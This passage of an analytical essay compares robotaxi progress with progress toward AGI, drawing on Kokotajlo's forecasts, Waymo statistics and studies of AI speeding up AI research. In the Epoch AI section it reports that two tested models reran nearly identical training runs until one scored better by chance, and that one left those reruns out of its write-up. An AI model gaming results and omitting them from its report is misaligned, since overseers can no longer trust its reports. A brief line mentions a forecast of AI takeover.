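Driving is difficult partly because of its long tail of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that remote jobs have a long tail too. The commenter wrote that human intelligence is "massive overkill" for 99% of what people do at work, and that employers hire people for the other 1%, where the requirements are undocumented and keep changing. A chatbot might already be better than the median customer-support agent on ordinary calls, but it could not replace the agent until it could also depart from the script or pass the customer to someone else when necessary.

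This is a serious problem for the argument from repeated attempts, because an employer who cannot write down what a good result looks like will struggle to check for one. It weakens the claim about stakes less, because an AI that mishandles a rare situation in an office will usually just annoy a customer or lose some money.

Another commenter argued that robotaxis might need AGI because of the long tail. People drive many millions of miles between fatal crashes, and those miles may include situations that only a general intelligence can handle. If so, robotaxis could not come first. Someone replied that a car only has to be safer than typical drivers, who have worse sensors and make "dumb mistakes" when their attention lapses. A car could handle the strangest situations worse than people do and still be safer overall, if those situations are rarer than the ordinary lapses it avoids.

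Waymo's figures fit this reply. Its cars had 2 injury crashes that involved no other road user, where human drivers would have had 72, and 15 collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. The improvement was smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 against 169. The other driver was probably to blame for most of those, since Streetsblog NYC reports that driverless cars in the IIHS study rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. A car evidently doesn't need AGI to be safer than human drivers on mapped city streets. But Streetsblog NYC calls the human standard "way too low", and if the public comes to agree, the strangest situations will matter more.

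### Karpathy's nines and Christiano's tests

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, thinks software has more in common with driving than Kokotajlo allows. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he had taken a perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was very close. He now considers demonstrations a poor guide. A system that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. In his experience, each nine takes the same amount of work. He said Tesla got through perhaps two or three nines in his five years there.

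At that pace, a system that works 90% of the time would need another 8 to 12 years to reach one failure in a million. This is a rule of thumb, and the number of nines depends on the unit used. Human drivers have 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, so they avoid one on 99.9996% of miles, which is more than five nines. The percentage would be lower per trip and lower still per year.

Karpathy applied the same reasoning to software that people depend on. A mistake can create a security hole and expose the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people, so he called the possible harm "almost unbounded". He made an exception for much of "vibe coding", his term for casual programming in which people let an AI write the code and barely read it.

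Christiano had argued the other side in the essay about his lost bets, calling it "pretty ungrounded" to expect reliability to hold back software engineering as much as it had held back self-driving. He reasoned that engineers write tests and think carefully about their code, whereas a driver makes a long series of snap judgements with no chance to check them. He added that the exceptional moments that matter in software are more often opportunities to take than mistakes to avoid.

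Christiano is right about errors that tests reveal. If a program calculates the wrong total, an AI can run the test, see the failure and try again before any customer is affected. Karpathy's example, a security hole, is different because a program may have one and still pass every test its engineers thought to write. Software companies have further protections, such as releasing a change to a few users first and withdrawing it if something goes wrong, but these do little against an attacker who copies the data before anyone notices. So Karpathy's nines probably apply to a minority of software work. Because that minority includes important tasks, the need for such reliability is enough to delay AGI as Kokotajlo defined it, but it would not prevent much less reliable AI from doing most of the programming.

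### Rules for cars and for AI

In 2023 Kokotajlo wrote that a company would face a lot of red tape to put a million robotaxis on the road, but could build an AGI, connect it to the internet and give it "the keys to your datacenter" without even having to report it. He expected rules for AI to appear but to remain lighter than those for robotaxis.

So far he has been right about the United States. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. Since 2014, the state has required companies that test self-driving cars to report crashes, and NHTSA has required similar reports nationwide since 2021, as IIHS explains. No American agency has to approve an AI model before a company trains or releases it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers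 to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. AI developers now have to report much more than in 2023, but they still need much less permission than a robotaxi company in California.

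The comparison is slightly unfair, because Kokotajlo compared deploying cars with developing AI. A robotaxi company can train its networks in a data centre without a permit, and an AI that practised medicine remotely would face licensing laws. The rules for cars are also looser than California's example suggests. Texas and Arizona have been more permissive, and NHTSA does not road-test driving software before companies use it. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that the current system for collecting crash data was not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Even so, a fleet that provided a million rides a day would probably need permission from many states and cities, while a company could build an AGI in its own data centre without it.

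## Breadth of skills, AI that does AI research, and the race so far

The best argument Kokotajlo could find for robotaxis coming first is that AGI requires far more skills than driving does. Even if most of those skills are easier than driving, a few are probably harder than anything a car has to do, and AGI will not arrive until developers have mastered all of them.

Suppose AGI requires *M* skills and driving requires *N*. If the two sets don't differ in any other way, each skill is equally likely to be the hardest, so the hardest is an AGI skill with probability *M*/(*M* + *N*). With 100 skills for AGI and 5 for driving, that is about 95%. Kokotajlo's other premises imply that the sets do differ, because driving software has to fit on a small computer and almost never fail. But some AGI skills have to be similarly reliable.

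Remote driving may be one of the important remote jobs that an AGI has to do. People who assist driverless cars from a distance or steer vehicles over a mobile network are remote workers. If their work counts as important, an AGI has to do it better than the best human, and its mistakes could kill people just as a robotaxi's could. Its only remaining advantage over a robotaxi on that task is that it can run in a data centre. One commenter described this arrangement as "a God advising the ant". Kokotajlo could answer that remote driving is too small an occupation to count, but he would still have to address the examples of X-rays and banking software.

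The comment that an AGI could design a robotaxi also supports the objection. Anyone with an AGI could soon have driving software, if such software is possible at all, but perfect driving software would not bring a company any closer to an AI accountant. In that sense AGI cannot be the easier problem, though it could still come first if developers reach it without solving driving along the way.

Kokotajlo replied that by the time AI has most of the skills involved in AGI, it will probably be speeding up AI research as well. He expects developers to have much better tools when they get to the remaining skills, though he does not deny that some of these are harder than driving.

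### Investment and profit

Another commenter thought Kokotajlo should instead have compared how much people invest in each problem and whether known methods can solve it. A chatbot only has to be worth $20 a month to its users. If OpenAI spent $1 billion a year, a little over 4 million subscribers would cover it. A robotaxi earns only the difference between the fare and the cost of the ride, and competition with human drivers limits the fare. Each new city also needs a depot and support staff before the first passenger pays, so a small service loses money.

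Events since then mostly support this. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. General Motors was spending about $2.4 billion a year on Cruise when Kokotajlo wrote his post, and later gave up. An AI that does only part of a programmer's job can still earn money to pay for developing the next one, whereas a taxi that does only part of a driver's job still needs the driver. Tesla is a partial exception, because it sells unfinished driving software to people who supervise it themselves.

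This argument could explain why AGI would arrive before robotaxis even if it is no easier to build. It also applies better to profitable AI than to AGI as Kokotajlo defined it. The commenter doubted that existing methods could handle every remote job, since many jobs lack the clear measure of success that an AI needs to learn by trial and error.

### The indirect route

Kokotajlo thought the indirect route, through automated AI research, had already begun in 2023, when ChatGPT and the programming assistant Copilot were speeding up coding a little. He accepted in the abstract that some part of AGI must be harder than safe driving, but when he went through the tasks of AI research, none seemed harder.

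In the post, he named forming concepts, having original insights and understanding research papers as possible exceptions. In the comments he added "coming up with new paradigms" and judging which experiments are worth running, which researchers call "research taste". He also mentioned working towards a goal over a long period, but doubted that automating research required much of it. He wrote that he would have taken these exceptions more seriously four years earlier, before AI systems could comment intelligently on research papers and write useful code.

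Kokotajlo expected a company that had automated research to choose AGI over robotaxis because the rewards are larger and because robotaxis face more regulation and physical constraints. The choice may matter less than he suggested, since a company could pursue both, and Alphabet already owns Waymo and a leading AI laboratory. Even if a company wanted both equally, AGI would probably come first, because faster research would do little to speed up building tens of thousands of cars or getting each city's service approved.

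### Can AI do AI research yet?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested some of the abilities on Kokotajlo's list in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had to invent a method for improving a language model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access. The researchers compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

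Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar training times, and Sol seemed to have achieved even that by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, which Fable 5 described in its working notes as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the repeats out of its write-up.

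A human would therefore have to check everything the models produced, which removes much of the benefit of automation. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also fell short of the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both still obstacles. They tested only one invention, and they expect the models to improve quickly.

In November METR published much more dramatic findings about Anthropic, which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Over 11 weeks, a small team studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current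 acceleration to AI.

Progress is between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check most of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the investigators found most informative.

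If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, whose wording Kokotajlo had borrowed to define AGI, works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Her argument, set out in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has two steps:

- **From overall progress to software.** AI improves through more training compute and through better software. If compute contributes growth of *c* and software contributes *s*, progress runs at *c* + *s*. To double this while compute grows as before, software has to contribute *c* + 2*s*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times its old rate. If the two used to contribute equally, software progress must triple.
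- **From software to labour.** Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour.

Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, and she raises it to about 10 because researchers use up easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement is weaker support than it looks because the result is very sensitive to how much labour matters compared with experiments, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

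Epoch AI and METR can both be right, because Epoch AI measured whether a model could complete a research project alone, and METR measured how fast a company advances when people and models work together. A model that does most of the coding can greatly speed up a researcher who still chooses the experiments. Anthropic also has stronger models than the ones Epoch AI tested. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could explain the data as a single jump rather than a lasting acceleration.

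The indirect route therefore seems to have begun, at least at one company. But the Epoch AI test suggests that Kokotajlo was right to worry about original ideas and research taste, and no one has yet shown that AI can do AI research without human researchers.

### Kokotajlo's forecasts, 2023 to 2026

In the August 2023 comments, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2027. When he and his co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025, his median for the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, had moved from 2027 to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he still considered 2027 the most likely year.

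The AI Futures Project has since forecast three more precise milestones:

- An **Automated Coder** is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.
- With a **Superhuman AI Researcher**, a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

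The Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the closest to AGI as the post defines it. It is slightly easier to achieve than AGI because it only has to match the best experts and can fail at a few tasks.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: November 2027 |
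| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the authors: likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | The authors: 35–65% before 2028 |

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains a simple calculation that the August forecast partly drew on. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubled every five months. He put the Automated Coder at a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. His median was six months earlier because he also considered other methods and evidence.

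The predicted date depends heavily on the starting estimate of the speed-up. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would push the date back to May 2029.

METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the much earlier forecasts in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take it to imply that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives roughly this figure, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at under 4%. They published the update quickly, warned of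 possible errors, and assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development by much.

If Kokotajlo meant by the end of 2027 when he wrote "by 2027" in 2023, the 50% he gave in the comments is the midpoint of the range that he and his colleagues now give for the Top-Expert-Dominating AI. After three years of evidence, including a long stretch in which he expected AGI later, their forecast is close to his from 2023, though this does not show that the old forecast was right.

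The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more cautious about the speed and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But he reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) that Christiano, who in 2023 gave a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2033, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

### Counting robotaxi rides

Kokotajlo briefly expected robotaxis to reach a million rides a day in 2025. That figure can be reconstructed by assuming that 500 cars each gave 20 rides a day, or 10,000 in total, followed by two years of tenfold growth a year. A commenter extended Cruise's growth to the end of 2027 and got a cumulative total approaching a trillion miles, but called the projection "wildly speculative". If each car drove as far as Waymo's Californian cars do today, the projection would have required about 14 million cars, which would have cost more than $2 trillion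 at Cruise's prices.

He then changed his mind back because of the *New York Times* report on Cruise's staff. One and a half workers per car would have meant that Cruise had moved the driver's work to other people and added to it. Vogt distinguished between requests for help and actual help, which mattered because a car that solves a problem while waiting does not need a person.

Waymo's current figures show far less frequent remote help than Cruise's. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses the company's state filings to report that remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or about 4 times per 100 rides. That is about once every 200 miles, compared with the once every 2.5 to 5 miles reported for Cruise. The figures may not be fully comparable, because Waymo's count covers stopped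 cars and could leave out help given to moving ones.

At the same rate, a million rides a day would produce 40,000 calls for help. If each took three minutes, remote staff would spend 2,000 hours a day on them, or less than three minutes per car in a fleet of 41,000. Staff would still be on call, but nobody would watch each car, so the service would meet the condition Kokotajlo had in mind when he rejected Cruise.

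Waymo is still well short of that number of rides. It gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier. It also operates in other states, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counts 14 cities in total. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (The Last Driver License Holder, 2026) puts the whole fleet at 3,800 cars or more and suggests that it gives about 4 million rides a month, or 130,000 a day.

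That estimate is probably too high. It assumes the San Francisco Bay Area alone has 1.4 million rides a month, which was about the average for all of California in the spring. Waymo has roughly 2,100 cars in the state, so each gives about 24 rides a day. If its cars elsewhere are as busy, the whole fleet gives around 90,000 rides a day, one-eleventh of Kokotajlo's threshold.

Rides in other countries count too. Baidu's Apollo Go, the largest Chinese service, passed 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, or about 36,000 a day. Tesla's rides count only when no employee is in the car to supervise. Its service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the car. The table shows how long it would take from September 2026 to reach a million rides a day, starting from Waymo's rides alone or from a hypothetical worldwide total of 200,000 a day.

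| Yearly growth | From 90,000 a day | From 200,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9 years (2032) | 4.0 years (2030) |
| Doubling | 3.5 years (2030) | 2.3 years (2029) |
| Tripling | 2.2 years (2028) | 1.5 years (2028) |
| Tenfold | 1.0 year (2027) | 0.7 years (2027) |

Waymo has probably grown faster nationally than in California, because it expanded from five cities to 14 during 2026. In California, its cars drove 18% more miles from July to September than in the previous three months, but rides fell by 3%, and nearly half of those miles had no passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, though preparations for new areas and a pause in freeway service could also explain the empty miles. For Waymo alone to reach a million rides a day before 2028, its daily rides would have to grow more than sixfold a year. A worldwide total of 200,000 rides a day would have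 to grow about three and a half times a year.
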